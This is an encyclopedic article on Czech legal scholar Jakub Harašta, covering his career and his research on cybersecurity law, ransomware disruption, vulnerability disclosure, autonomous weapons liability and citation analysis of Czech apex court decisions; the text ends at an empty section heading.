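# Jakub Harašta: Czech scholar of cybersecurity law and legal technology

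## Education, posts and teaching at Masaryk University

Jakub Harašta is a Czech legal scholar and assistant professor at the Institute of Law and Technology, which teaches and researches information technology law at Masaryk University's Faculty of Law in Brno. He has worked there since 2013. He first studied the law of cybersecurity and of state operations in cyberspace, then citations among Czech court decisions. He now also runs experiments on how lawyers and laypeople react to legal text written by artificial intelligence.

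His field has two halves, which outsiders easily confuse. One is the law that governs information technology, such as the rules on network security, personal data or online copyright. The other is legal informatics, the study of how people use computers to store, search and analyse legal information. Legal informatics covers databases of judgments and lawyers' use of large language models (LLMs) to draft contracts. LLMs are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and write documents. A statute on what the makers of these models may do would belong to information technology law.

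According to the Bulgarian website netlaw.bg, Masaryk University's law faculty in Brno set up a workgroup for law and information technology in 2005, the first academic unit in the Czech Republic to specialise in the two fields together. The group was meant to develop a full set of master's courses, coordinate research with foreign partners and give legal advice to public and private technology projects.

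### Degrees and thesis subjects

Harašta took all four of his degrees at Masaryk University. The Czech title Mgr. (*magistr*) denotes a master's degree. A law graduate earns the JUDr. with a further thesis and examination, but it is not a research doctorate. Masaryk University's *Curriculum Vitae* of Radim Polčák, Harašta's supervisor, lists the JUDr. as a "rigorous" degree at level 7 of the European Qualifications Framework, the same level as the Mgr. The research doctorate is the Ph.D., at level 8. The next steps are the habilitation, which carries the title *docent* (associate professor), and the full professorship, neither of which Harašta holds.

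He earned his first degree, the Mgr. in law, in 2013. In his thesis on the legal aspects of Czech cybersecurity, *Právní aspekty kybernetické bezpečnosti ČR*, he started by searching the literature for an agreed meaning of "cybersecurity". He treated cybersecurity as highly important but held that it must respect informational self-determination, a person's control over information about themselves. For his JUDr. in 2015, he wrote on how international law applies to cyber operations, still from the standpoint of Czech cybersecurity.

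Harašta then completed his Ph.D. in the faculty's programme on the law of information and communication technologies, again under Polčák. He submitted his dissertation, *Princip technologické neutrality v kybernetické bezpečnosti*, in September 2017 and defended it in February 2018. In it, he disputes the standing that legal scholars usually give to technology neutrality, the idea that law should regulate effects or conduct without favouring or naming a particular technology.

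Two years after his doctorate, he finished a second master's degree at the university's Faculty of Social Studies, in political science with a specialisation in security and strategic studies. According to the CV in Masaryk University's *JUDr. Mgr. Jakub Harašta, Ph.D*, his thesis dealt with cyber exercises and the involvement of legal advisers in them. In a cyber exercise, teams practise responding to a simulated attack. The "Mgr." in his full title refers to this degree, since Czech lawyers customarily write JUDr. in place of the Mgr. in law.

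### Posts and research stays

Harašta has had little legal practice outside the university. He worked for a time at the law office of Valters Gencs in Riga, before taking his academic post, according to his *Author profile* in the Czech military journal Vojenské rozhledy. In 2013 and 2014 he was a trainee attorney in Brno under Michal Gruber. By then he was already an assistant at the Institute, a job he combined with external doctoral study. He also joined two European research projects, one on automated recognition technologies and one on security technologies that protect privacy. Polčák led Masaryk's share of both.

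He became an assistant professor (*odborný asistent*) in 2018, the year he defended his doctorate. The Institute translates the same rank as "senior assistant professor" in its English staff list.

In May 2026, Harašta's Masaryk University profile showed that, alongside his work at the law faculty, he worked part time in information security management, a field close to his legal teaching, at the university's Institute of Computer Science. The projects the university lists for him include two under Miroslav Bartošek of the same institute. One, in 2021, aimed to raise the level of cybersecurity at public universities. The other, in 2022, aimed to help them introduce information security management systems, the rules and procedures by which an organisation protects its data.

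His stays abroad follow the changes in his research fairly closely. After a stay at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków in 2014, he went to the University of Haifa in 2015 to study the protection of critical infrastructure (systems, such as power supply, on which a society depends). From April to December he led a project there at the Minerva Center for the Rule of Law under Extreme Conditions. In 2017 he was at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn to work on citation and network analysis of case law. Citation analysis examines which court decisions cite which others and what this shows about their influence. Network analysis represents the decisions as points and the citations as lines between them. A three-year Czech grant on the relevance of case law had begun that year.

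In 2018 he returned to security, visiting the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn to work on cyber exercises. He also held a postdoctoral position at Haifa's law faculty, under Tal Zarsky, with a project on the role of lawyers in such exercises. He took up the same questions in his 2020 political science thesis. The last stay on his CV, at Exeter Law School in 2019, concerned international law in cyberspace. That year he also contributed to and reviewed the *International Cyber Law in Practice: Interactive Toolkit*, an online resource hosted by the Tallinn centre. He joined the academic review committee of the centre's annual International Conference on Cyber Conflict (CyCon) in 2018 and has published in its proceedings several times since.

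### Teaching, supervision and editing

Harašta taught the faculty's compulsory course in legal informatics while still a doctoral student. A short biography from those years, Právní prostor's *JUDr. Jakub Harašta*, accompanies two of his articles on electronic access to the law. It includes a dry remark that there is reportedly quite a lot to repair, both in commercial legal databases and in how the state gives people access to law.

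Harašta still teaches legal informatics. Masaryk University lists him for it, and for a course on electronic evidence, in every term from autumn 2024 to spring 2027. He teaches cybersecurity law each spring and a course on regulating disruptive technologies each autumn. A course on the law of modern conflict first appears on the list in autumn 2026. He also teaches smaller practical courses, including one on information security and data protection and one on finding European Union law and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights.

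Harašta has drawn on his research in two teaching projects. In 2020 he led the preparation of study materials for the legal informatics courses. In 2023 and 2024 he worked under Petr Mrkývka on a project to add a table-top exercise to the courses on cybersecurity law and cybercrime. In a table-top exercise, participants talk through a simulated incident and decide what they would do, without touching any real system. The exercise for law students is a smaller version of those he studied in Tallinn and Haifa.

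From 2016 to 2023, Harašta also taught a full-day course on working with legal information at the Judicial Academy, the Czech training body for judges and prosecutors. He taught it with Matěj Myška and Jakub Míšek, two colleagues from the Institute.

His CV lists one doctoral student, Tereza Novotná, who worked on network analysis in law from 2018 to 2023. In 2020, while still his student, she led a university project that tested the automatic processing of court decisions on users, and Harašta took part in it. Novotná is now a research fellow at the Institute and one of his most frequent co-authors.

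Harašta also edits the *Masaryk University Journal of Law and Technology*, an English-language journal published since 2007. According to its *About the Journal* page, it publishes two issues a year of original, double-blind reviewed articles on information technology law, from privacy and intellectual property to cyber warfare. Harašta became deputy editor-in-chief in 2014 and editor-in-chief in 2018, a post Polčák had held before him. His CV is a weak guide to his current positions because it is dated February 2023, although works from 2024 have since been added. Masaryk University's *Members of the Institute* still listed him as editor-in-chief in November 2025, with Andrej Krištofík as his deputy.

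Harašta joined the organising committee of the Institute's international Cyberspace conference in 2013 and that of its national counterpart, Czech Law and Information Technology, in 2015. According to Masaryk University, he helped organise both in 2025.

### Collaborators

Harašta rarely publishes alone, and the same few names recur throughout his work. Polčák, the senior figure among them, is a professor of legal theory and information technology law who supervised both Harašta's first thesis and his doctoral thesis. He founded the journal and the Cyberspace conference, headed the Institute before Myška, and advised the European Commission on robotics and data protection in 2017 and 2018. Several of the larger grants Harašta worked on were Polčák's, including one from 2015 to 2017 on the legal framework for collecting, storing and using research data.

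Míšek is an assistant professor at the Institute who works on privacy, personal data and the governance of public data. His subjects also include the regulation of artificial intelligence, according to Wolters Kluwer's *O autorovi / autorech*, the notes on contributors to a Czech textbook of information technology law. Jaromír Šavelka researches artificial intelligence and law. He was the first author of a 2021 paper on whether a model trained to analyse legal texts in one language and jurisdiction can do the same in another. Harašta and Novotná were among its many co-authors. Šavelka also contributed to the group's book on citation analysis and later to its experiments with language models.

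Myška, an associate professor, specialises in intellectual property. He has worked at the Institute since 2010 and headed it since 2024. He and Harašta have shared projects more than a single line of research. The largest project was a Czech Science Foundation grant that Myška led from 2017 to 2019, with Harašta taking part for the first two years. It concerned how to adapt the exceptions and limitations to copyright (uses that the law permits without the owner's consent) to digital networks. It also covered the related rights of performers and others, and the separate right that European law gives to the makers of databases. Copyright has remained a minor subject in Harašta's own writing.

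Harašta, Míšek and Myška had already published an article together in the *European Data Protection Law Review* in 2015, when Míšek was a doctoral candidate and the other two were research fellows. In 2016 Myška led a university project on the methodology of citation analysis, a step towards Harašta's later work with court decisions.

The most regular tie is administrative, through the Institute's numbered series of research projects called Law and Technology. The projects mostly run for one year each and use university money meant to support student research. Masaryk University's lists of Harašta's projects include rounds from 2016 to 2025. Polčák led the rounds of 2016 and 2017, and Myška has led the later ones. The projects give little evidence of who wrote what, but they show that a small group has shared its funding and doctoral students for a decade.

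### Current role and projects

As of 2026, Harašta is still an assistant professor and holds the part-time post in information security. He sits on the board that oversees the master's programme in law and on the rector's working group for security programmes and research. In April 2025, Masaryk University also listed him as a member of the law faculty's publishing board, but his 2026 profile no longer includes that role.

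In 2021 and 2022, Harašta led a project for the Czech Ministry of the Interior on which restrictions on freedom of movement are technologically possible and which are constitutional. He later co-wrote an article with Ladislav Vyhnánek and others on how constitutional courts reviewed the rules governments made during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Harašta's main current responsibility is at the Center for Inequality and Open Society, which runs from January 2025 to December 2028. Masaryk University names him as the leader of its part. The law faculty of Charles University in Prague coordinates the center under the economist Josef Montag, and the other partners are Charles University's Faculty of Social Sciences and the Prague University of Economics and Business. Charles University's *About* lists a budget of about 148 million Czech crowns. Researchers in economics, law and psychology study how technological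 change and the decisions of public authorities affect justice and equal opportunity. Charles University's *Center for Issues of Inequality and Open Society (CONOS)* lists subjects including changes in democratic debate, disparities between judges' decisions, and inequalities that affect vulnerable people. The research on judges' decisions is closest to Harašta's earlier work on Czech case law. The partners have promised 34 publications in journals from the top quarter of their fields, as well as software and policy papers.

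He also takes part in CZDEMOS4AI, which began in September 2024 and runs to the end of 2029. The name stands for a "beneficent multi-agent AI avatar in a small democratic society", and the project aims to build AI assistants that help people in Czech public life and leave the decisions to them. The Technology Agency of the Czech Republic supports the project with 125 million crowns, according to Charles University's *Umělá inteligence ve službách občanů* (2025). Nik Hynek of Charles University leads the consortium, and Polčák leads Masaryk's team.

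By June 2026 the researchers had four assistants ready to show to outsiders, for history teaching, media and security, law, and professionals who treat digital addictions. *Local, verifiable, under human oversight* (2026) comes from prg.ai, a partner in the project, but describes its difficulties openly. Ján Matejka of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of State and Law directs the legal assistant, which draws on roughly 300,000 legal documents. The team plans to connect it to the state's electronic collection of legislation. The developers found that the model could give markedly different, even contradictory, answers to the same question. Matejka believes law has no room for probabilistic answers, and his team has made it a basic requirement that users can check the sources behind each answer.

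## Cybersecurity, state cyber operations and autonomous weapons

### Technology neutrality

Before finishing his doctorate, Harašta co-wrote a book on cybersecurity law, *Právní problémy kybernetické bezpečnosti* ("Legal problems of cybersecurity") (Polčák, Harašta and Stupka, 2016). It covers information security, computer crime and cyber war in a little over 200 pages. Because equipment and attacks change faster than parliaments amend statutes, lawyers commonly argue that the law should be neutral towards technology. Harašta wrote his doctoral thesis on this idea.

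A statute on hospital records could require hospitals to protect the records in a way that suits the risk, or to use a particular method of encryption. Naming the method makes the rule easier to follow and to inspect. But hospitals would have to keep using the method even after somebody had broken it, and the rule favours the companies that sell it. Advocates of technology neutrality prefer the first, more general wording. Many also want the law to treat an activity the same way whatever equipment people use for it, so that an e-mail contract is as binding as a paper one.

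Harašta observes in the thesis that legal scholars often present neutrality as the default principle for any regulation of technological development and its social effects. He analysed that literature with cybersecurity in mind and concluded that technology neutrality does not exist as a regulatory principle. Someone could accept this conclusion and still think that open wording is often the better choice.

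There are good reasons to accept his conclusion. Neutral wording can conflict with equal treatment, as the history of signatures shows. A statute that requires a "signature" mentions no technology, but it favours paper while it is unclear whether a typed name or a digital certificate counts. Legislators had to write specific rules for electronic signatures so that electronic documents would be treated equally. Cybersecurity law has the further problem that its whole subject is computers and networks. NIS 2, the EU's 2022 directive on network security, contains both approaches. It requires member states to encourage technical standards without imposing or favouring a particular type of technology, but it also lists multi-factor authentication, in which users prove their identity in more than one way, among the measures that organisations should take where appropriate.

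If Harašta is right, legislators cannot settle a drafting question by invoking neutrality and must justify their choice case by case. Open wording lasts longer, but it leaves interpretation to the organisations that must comply and, eventually, to regulators and courts. A large hospital with its own security team can interpret such wording, but a village school may prefer to be told which measures to buy.

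One could object that legal principles often yield to other considerations and remain principles. Courts weigh free speech against privacy, for example, and free speech is still considered a principle. EU telecommunications law has also for years included technological neutrality among regulators' goals. That is good evidence that neutrality can be a legal goal in a particular sector, but much weaker evidence that it is the starting point for all regulation of technology, which is the view Harašta disputes. His conclusion has less force against people who treat neutrality as one consideration among several, though they have already given up most of what the word "principle" implies.

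### Disrupting ransomware groups

Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a victim's data until the victim pays. Criminals now often copy the data as well and threaten to publish it. In *Releasing the Hounds?*, Bátrla and Harašta (2022) asked whether offensive cyber operations, or the threat of them, affect the groups behind these attacks. The "hounds" are mainly military and intelligence hackers. They trace the expression, in a footnote, to a May 2020 episode of the podcast *Risky Business*.

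They first argue that policing has failed to stop ransomware. Most of the top groups live in countries that shelter them, so an arrest warrant from Prague or Washington has little effect. Officials and security companies have therefore come to see ransomware as a national security threat that governments should counter by every means they have, including cyber operations.

Bátrla and Harašta then look at how the criminals organise their business. In "ransomware-as-a-service", developers supply the software and affiliates carry out the attacks. A market has grown up around them. Van Benthem and Radu (2025), in *Responding to Ransomware Within the Boundaries of International Law*, quote the pair's list of its participants, which includes merchants who sell access to victims' networks, money launderers, escrow services and customer support staff. This market makes the groups hard to destroy,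 because they can replace a lost server or supplier, but it also gives a government more points to attack. Criminals cannot sue one another, so they depend heavily on reputation, and few will want to work with a gang that has let a foreign agency into its systems.

Bátrla and Harašta draw their evidence from three cases they consider highly representative: REvil, Conti, and DarkSide, which reappeared as BlackMatter. They conclude that cyber operations can disrupt even professional and highly skilled groups. They suggest that even if a group returns under a new name, its technology, staff and reputation will suffer in the medium to long term. They call cyber operations an essential tool but doubt that they are a "silver bullet".

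Three cases can show that disruption is possible, but not how often it works, particularly when the same groups had other problems at the time. Conti's internal messages, for instance, were leaked after the group pledged support for Russia in its war against Ukraine.

Later evidence is mixed. According to the CyberPeace Institute's *Ransomware Follow the Threat Actor* (2025), the takedowns of ALPHV/BlackCat in 2023 and LockBit in 2024 disrupted specific operations, but law enforcement had limited overall impact. Uren (2025), in *Law Enforcement Is Finally Making Progress on Ransomware*, was more hopeful and thought that Operation Endgame, a joint campaign by police from several countries, might be damaging the ransomware ecosystem. Dutch police had just announced that, with American and Finnish authorities, they had taken down AVCheck, a service that let criminals test whether antivirus programs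 would detect their software. Many gangs can depend on one such supplier, so targeting suppliers fits Bátrla and Harašta's picture of a market better than targeting a single ransomware brand.

All of these were police operations, so they are an imperfect test of what soldiers or spies could do. But police operations are becoming harder to distinguish from military and intelligence ones. Wilde and Landi (2024), in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, describe Western police agencies that now run their own disruptive cyber operations. They consider the trend generally positive but see new policy problems at home and abroad.

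Bátrla and Harašta write mainly about whether such operations work, but an effective operation can still be unlawful. For example, a gang in one country might lock the computers of hospitals in another. The victim state might then want to disable the gang's servers but not expect the host state to agree.

Van Benthem and Radu set out the international law that would apply. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs may also apply if it is read broadly, because the operation takes away the host state's control over its own policing. If its effects were serious enough, the operation could amount to a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits.

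States disagree about when a cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty. The African Union considers any unauthorised access by a state to systems in another state's territory unlawful, however slight the harm. Most states consider such access unlawful only if its effects reach some minimum level. The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule, which leaves it freer to conduct such operations. The Czech Republic accepts the rule, and its 2024 position paper gives ransomware as an example of a breach. Czech officials who wanted to disable servers abroad would have to take their own government's interpretation of the law into account.

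A state that breaks one of these rules may still have a justification. The most promising is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that responds to an earlier wrong by another state. Sheltering the gang may be enough to count as that earlier wrong, even if the host state did not run it, because under the rule in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 a state must not knowingly allow people to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. This helps a victim state considerably, because it is hard to prove that a criminal group's acts are legally those of a government. According to Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026), Russia often evades responsibility for this reason. Countermeasures must be proportionate and can never involve force.

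A state can also plead necessity, even if the host state has done nothing wrong. It must show that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it did not seriously harm another state's essential interests. The Dutch government counts the electricity grid, water supply and banking system among such interests. A wave of attacks on hospitals might well qualify, but an attack on a furniture company almost certainly would not.

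These rules limit one advantage that Bátrla and Harašta claim for cyber operations, which is that they can bypass some of the limits on law enforcement. A military hacker does not need an extradition treaty or help from foreign police, but international law still restricts what a state's military can do. Bátrla and Harašta could best reply that the safe haven that defeats ordinary policing also gives grounds for a countermeasure. A government would still have to show in each case that the host state knew, or should have known, about the gang and failed to act.

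### Finding and reporting security flaws

Hackers who look for flaws in computer systems so that the owners can repair them may face prosecution. *The Legal Aspects of Cybersecurity Vulnerability Disclosure* (2024), by Vostoupal, Stupka, Harašta, František Kasl, Pavel Loutocký and Kamil Malinka, examines the legal position of these hackers in the Czech Republic. It covers responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the owner about a flaw and allows time for a repair, and bug bounty programmes, in which an organisation invites outsiders to search its systems and rewards them for what they find.

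Vostoupal and colleagues sort the legal risks of looking for security flaws into criminal, administrative and civil ones, and they include the risks to an organisation that launches a bounty programme. A patient might notice that a clinic's website seems to offer her other people's test results, and open one to make sure. She would then have entered a part of the system that the clinic never meant her to see, and Czech criminal law punishes unauthorised access. She would also have read a stranger's health data, which raises questions under data protection law. If her test crashed the website, the clinic might sue her for its losses.

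They propose technical, organisational or legal remedies for each risk. Any such scheme depends heavily on permission. If the clinic had published rules on who may test which systems and how, the patient could have checked them before opening the file, and a prosecutor would find it much harder to call her access unauthorised.

Vostoupal and colleagues found two problems that existing tools and laws cannot sufficiently reduce. The first is anonymity, because a finder who fears prosecution needs to know that the recipient of the report will keep their name confidential. The second is that public bodies may lack the power to consent to testing. A Czech public authority may act only where the law empowers it, while a private company may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. A ministry that wants to invite outsiders to test its systems would therefore want a statute that clearly allows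 it. The authors think both problems will probably require legislation.

NIS 2 helps with part of this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Protecting good faith security research* notes that each member state must include a policy on coordinated disclosure in its national cybersecurity strategy. Each state must also appoint a coordinator between finders and owners and allow anonymous reporting. However, the directive does not give finders immunity from prosecution. It only encourages states to adopt guidelines on the matter, though they may give stronger protection.

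The Czech legislator followed the directive's model. According to *CZ CVD Policy*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the draft of the new Czech Cybersecurity Act gave the role of national coordinator to the Governmental CERT, an incident response team within the national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB. Under the draft, any person or company could report a flaw to the team, whose job as coordinator is to find the affected organisations, negotiate a timetable for disclosure and inform its counterparts in other countries where necessary. The patient could therefore report the flaw with less worry, but a prosecutor might still ask how she came to open the file, because a right to report does not include a right to test.

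Belgium has gone further. Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law* describes a special legal protection that can apply even where the organisation has no disclosure policy or the hacker has gone beyond it. An intruder who is caught can therefore claim that he was about to report the flaw, and a hospital may have to put up with a test it never agreed to, even at a busy time. A legislator can reduce these dangers by protecting only people who do no more than they need to prove the flaw and who report it promptly. Consent is still the cleaner solution where the owner is willing to give it, but it does nothing for systems whose owners have never considered the question, and those owners may need outside help most.

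### Autonomous weapons and criminal responsibility

Harašta has also returned to the law of armed conflict, partly through work on outer space. His Masaryk University CV lists a 2024 CyCon paper in which Anna Blechová, Harašta and Kasl examined the legal position of space debris as a weapon. For CyCon 2026, the university lists *The Final Frontier or the Final Panopticon?*, on how to reconcile space law with the law of armed conflict and data protection.

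In *Challenges of autonomous weapon systems for international criminal law*, Harašta, Kasl and Vostoupal (2026) asked how well Czech law could cope with weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. They examined the rules on the use of force, soldiers' conduct, criminal liability and jurisdiction, and reached a mixed conclusion, reflected in their subtitle, "from Czechia with mixed feelings".

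They find Czech law flexible, technology-neutral and in line with EU and NATO standards. Because it is flexible, a court could apply existing offences to a new weapon without waiting for parliament to amend them. But they also find that the law is reactive and that the country has hardly debated the recent challenges. They want more transparent and precise rules, so that people know in advance who is accountable and the state meets its international obligations.

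Praise for neutrality is compatible with the thesis, since a statute can have neutral wording without any general principle that requires it. For autonomous weapons, the neutral wording is also part of the problem, because it leaves so much for a court to work out afterwards.

A country that reacts to rules made elsewhere may have to wait for them. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and still had no binding rules in November 2026.

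Suppose that, in the meantime, a Czech unit on a mission abroad launches an autonomous drone to destroy armoured vehicles in a valley. The drone mistakes a column of farm tractors for armoured vehicles and kills nine civilians, although nobody chose the tractors as a target.

A drone cannot stand trial because the International Criminal Court tries only human beings and criminal liability traditionally presupposes a human will. Fenyk (2026) examines that requirement in Czech law and compares human defendants with AI systems in *Freedom of Will as a Prerequisite for Criminal Liability*.

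The soldier who launched the drone is the nearest human defendant. To convict him of the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor must prove intent, and an honest mistake about the tractors would normally rule that out. But Czech law defines intent fairly broadly, to include knowing that harm may result and accepting it. The soldier might meet that definition if he had seen the drone mistake tractors for tanks in training and launched it over farmland anyway, but probably not if he had no such warning. Carelessness alone could still support a charge of negligent killing, a much lesser crime.

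His commander gave the order, so the same questions about knowledge and intent apply to her. Under international criminal law, commanders are also responsible for crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing. This doctrine is usually understood to require a subordinate who has committed a crime, but the soldier may not have committed one, and the drone is equipment, so it doesn't count as a subordinate.

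The official who approved the drone and the engineers who developed it are further removed from the strike. The Czech Republic and other states that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. An official who ignored bad test results during that check would be at some legal risk. The engineers may have finished their work years earlier without any particular war in mind, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they intended or even foresaw this strike. Czech courts, unlike the International Criminal Court, can convict companies, so the manufacturer might conceivably face a charge in the Czech Republic.

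The Czech state could owe reparations even if no individual were convicted, because state responsibility is separate from criminal guilt. In *Attributability of Acts of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Capabilities*, Vostoupal (2025) examines the related question of when a state is responsible for what its autonomous cyber-defence systems do.

Nine people could therefore die without anyone being guilty of a war crime. This is nothing new. Soldiers have always made honest mistakes, and criminal law does not require a culprit for every tragedy, which is a good reason not to stretch the notion of intent to fit somebody. But when an artillery crew shells the wrong convoy, a court can ask what the crew saw and whether they should have looked again. With the drone, the court must examine decisions that several people made months or years apart. Unless the law specifies what each of them had to check, it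 will be hard to say which of them was negligent. The more precise rules that Harašta and colleagues call for could specify those checks without describing any particular weapon. For example, a duty to test a system on the kind of terrain where the army means to use it would also apply to the army's next drone.

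## Czech court decisions as research data

Czech courts decide cases mainly by applying statutes, and no statute generally requires judges to follow case law. Even so, the decisions of the three apex courts (the Supreme Court, the Supreme Administrative Court and the Constitutional Court) guide later cases. People are entitled to expect courts to treat similar cases similarly, so judges and attorneys look for earlier decisions and argue from them.

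A researcher needs the decisions in bulk to study this practice at scale. All three courts had searchable websites in the 2010s, but visitors could only open decisions one at a time, and the commercial databases offered no better access. In 2016 the Czech Ombudsman concluded that the government was failing to give citizens enough legal information of suitable quality.

### Early criticism

Harašta's two articles for Právní prostor dealt with electronic access to the law. He also criticised how lawyers cite decisions, complaining in a 2015 article for Revue pro právo a technologie that authors often forget that a citation should let the reader find the document. At worst, the reader cannot find the decision because the citation is unintelligible or leads to a rare source. In milder cases, several versions exist and the reader cannot tell which one the author meant.

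Hanych and Harašta (2017) pointed out in *Sběrné odkazy k judikatuře a využití citační analýzy ke zvýšení transparentnosti rozhodování* that courts often invoke "settled case law" without making clear which decisions they mean. This makes it almost impossible to check whether those decisions dealt with the same problem, and a poorly reasoned opinion can spread from one court to the next.

Harašta later compared three commercial databases, ASPI, Beck-online and Codexis, in *Srovnávací studie právních informačních systémů* (2020). He searched each for the case law on individual provisions of the data protection and copyright acts, and the results overlapped by less than 20%. Each provider's editors link decisions to provisions under their own rules, so the case law a lawyer finds depends partly on which database the office subscribes to. Full-text searches gave more similar but generally less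 precise results.

### The Czech Court Decisions Corpus

*The Czech Court Decisions Corpus (CzCDC)* (Novotná and Harašta, 2019) released 237,723 apex court decisions as plain text for anyone to download. The decisions date from 1 January 1993 to 30 September 2018 and contain about 460 million words. The Supreme Court issued 111,977 of them, the Constitutional Court 73,086, and the Supreme Administrative Court, founded only in 2003, 52,660.

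Novotná and Harašta began with freedom of information requests. The Constitutional Court and the Supreme Administrative Court sent all their decisions, in two different file formats. The Supreme Court could not supply its decisions free of charge, so the researchers downloaded them from its website in batches of several hundred. They converted everything to plain text and recorded each decision's docket number, date and court.

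They compared the corpus with commercial databases and estimated that it held over 99% of the decisions of the Constitutional Court and the Supreme Administrative Court, but only about 91% of the Supreme Court's. The Supreme Court does not put some types of decision online, such as those recognising foreign judgments, and many from the 1990s are missing from its website. The corpus has no Supreme Court decisions from before 1997 and only 44 from 1999, against 1,949 from 2000. Its decisions from the 1990s therefore come almost entirely from the Constitutional Court.

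Lower court decisions are missing altogether. The state opened a database of them only in 2020, and it contains no earlier decisions. Králík (2020) found that Czech law did not expressly require courts to publish all their decisions, and that only internal rules governed publication.

### Extracting the references

The plain text of court decisions does not mark which other decisions they cite, and almost a quarter of a million decisions are too many to read through. In *Citation Data of Czech Apex Courts*, Harašta, Novotná and Šavelka (2020) identified the citations with software and corrected the results by hand. Their main difficulty was that Czech courts have no single citation standard and refer even to their own decisions in many different ways.

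The decision the apex courts cite most often is a Constitutional Court order of 27 May 2004, docket number IV. ÚS 73/03. "IV." stands for the court's fourth panel, "ÚS" for the Constitutional Court, and "73/03" for case number 73 of 2003.

The software first divides the judgment into parts, such as the header, the history of the case, the parties' submissions, the court's own argumentation and any dissent. It then keeps only the argumentation, because the aim is to learn what judges rely on. If the order appeared only in the losing party's submissions, the software would exclude it at this step.

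A second model then looks for identifiers of court decisions in the argumentation. Both models use conditional random fields, a statistical method that labels pieces of text based on their context, and both were trained on decisions marked up by hand. An earlier version of the second model also looked for other components of a reference, but the team had trouble combining them, so it kept only the identifiers. In the example, the model should mark "IV. ÚS 73/03", but it might mark only "ÚS 73/03" and omit the panel number.

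The team then found and repaired incomplete identifiers by hand, which in this example means restoring the "IV.". Next, they used both rules and manual work to sort the identifiers by court and convert them to a standard form. The letters "ÚS" show that the example belongs to the Constitutional Court, and "IV.ÚS 73/2003" would become the same entry as "IV. ÚS 73/03". Finally, they looked for the matching text in the corpus, which paired the Supreme Court's judgment with the order it cites.

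Before manual correction, 73% of the passages the software marked were exactly right, and it found 72% of the references. Counting partly correct passages such as "ÚS 73/03" raises these figures to 85% and 79%. Manual correction can fix a damaged identifier, but someone checking the software's output will not notice a reference it missed entirely. Perhaps a fifth of the references are therefore missing, and Harašta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extract them all.

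The software marked about 903,000 passages. After repairing, sorting and standardising these, the team had roughly 490,000 references to apex court decisions and linked 459,198 of them, or 94%, to a text in the corpus. The table shows the linked references, with the citing court on the left.

| Citing court | To the Supreme Court | To the Supreme Administrative Court | To the Constitutional Court |
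|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 140,355 | 658 | 76,003 |
| Supreme Administrative Court | 1,191 | 84,728 | 13,473 |
| Constitutional Court | 7,474 | 2,168 | 133,148 |

Each court mostly cites itself. The Supreme Court cites the Constitutional Court ten times as often as the Constitutional Court cites it. The two supreme courts rarely cite each other, as one might expect, since they deal with different branches of law.

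### What a citation count measures

Both datasets came from a project that Polčák led from 2017 to 2019 under Czech Science Foundation grant GA17-20645S. The project's title translates roughly as "Exact assessment of the applied relevance of case law". Masaryk University credits Novotná with the collections of texts, Harašta with the citation dataset and the case studies, and Terezie Smejkalová, a legal theorist at the faculty, with the theory. The main publication was *Citační analýza judikatury* ("Citation analysis of case law"), a 256-page book by Harašta, Smejkalová and colleagues (2021).

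The group concluded that the apex courts' citations point to a weak form of *stare decisis*, the doctrine that courts should follow earlier decisions in similar cases. In the weak form, an earlier decision is evidence of a legal rule but does not bind the judge, and a line of similar decisions counts for more than a single one.

They also found no sign that judges prefer to cite the decisions that legal theory ranks highest, such as those of a full court or those that settle the merits of a case. They explained judges' choices using the idea of "optimal relevance", borrowed from research on communication. On this view, a judge who is free to choose what to cite does what is needed for the judgment to be accepted as correct and persuasive, and weighs the benefit of another citation against the effort of finding it. A citation would then show that a judge considered a decision useful, but not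 that the decision is important.

For example, 6,112 decisions in the group's data cite IV. ÚS 73/03, yet it is only an order by one panel, and courts use it to support an elementary point about their own powers. In *Kvantitativní přístup v kvalitativní doméně práva*, a reply to critics of the book, Smejkalová, Novotná and Harašta (2023) refuse to call such decisions the most important. They are more interested in why judges feel the need to cite anything for so basic a statement.

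The dataset also introduces error because it records that a citation exists but not what the judge did with it, so a decision's citation count rises equally whether a later court follows or rejects it. Harašta, Míšek and colleagues had foreseen this problem in an earlier paper, *Rozměry citací v právu a anotační konvence*. Their method for marking up references by hand gave each reference a "polarity" as well as a source, a target and an argument. People recorded polarity in a sample of 350 decisions, but the large dataset leaves it out.

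Judges also use earlier decisions without citing them. The group found a cluster of Supreme Court decisions that repeat the same passage without attribution. A decision can therefore influence many later ones and still have a low citation count.

If judges cite what they can easily find, the editors who decide what appears in a commercial database's search results also influence citation counts. Smejkalová and colleagues reply that judges use different databases, commentaries and colleagues' advice, so any one editor's influence fades over many decisions and years. This argument is plausible for small differences between databases, but it would fail if most judges relied on the same one, and the citation data cannot show which database a judge used.

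Ondřej Kadlec, one of the critics, raised a more basic objection. A full-court judgment may matter most when a judge wants to depart from it and needs strong reasons to do so, while almost any decision will do for a routine point. Counting both kinds of citation together could hide any extra weight that full-court judgments carry. Smejkalová and colleagues concede that their analysis is too coarse to rule this out and that finding out would require reading the decisions. Their finding about judges' preferences is therefore best taken as a result about citations in general. It leaves open what happens in the hard cases, where precedent matters most.

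In two small case studies published in 2021, Smejkalová and Novotná found that when judges cited a rarely cited decision, it tended to have facts similar to those of the case before them. Heavily cited decisions were more often cited for procedural reasons. A lawyer looking for a case like her client's may therefore do better with a rarely cited decision, which a database that ranks results by citations would place low on the list.

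### From citations to similar texts

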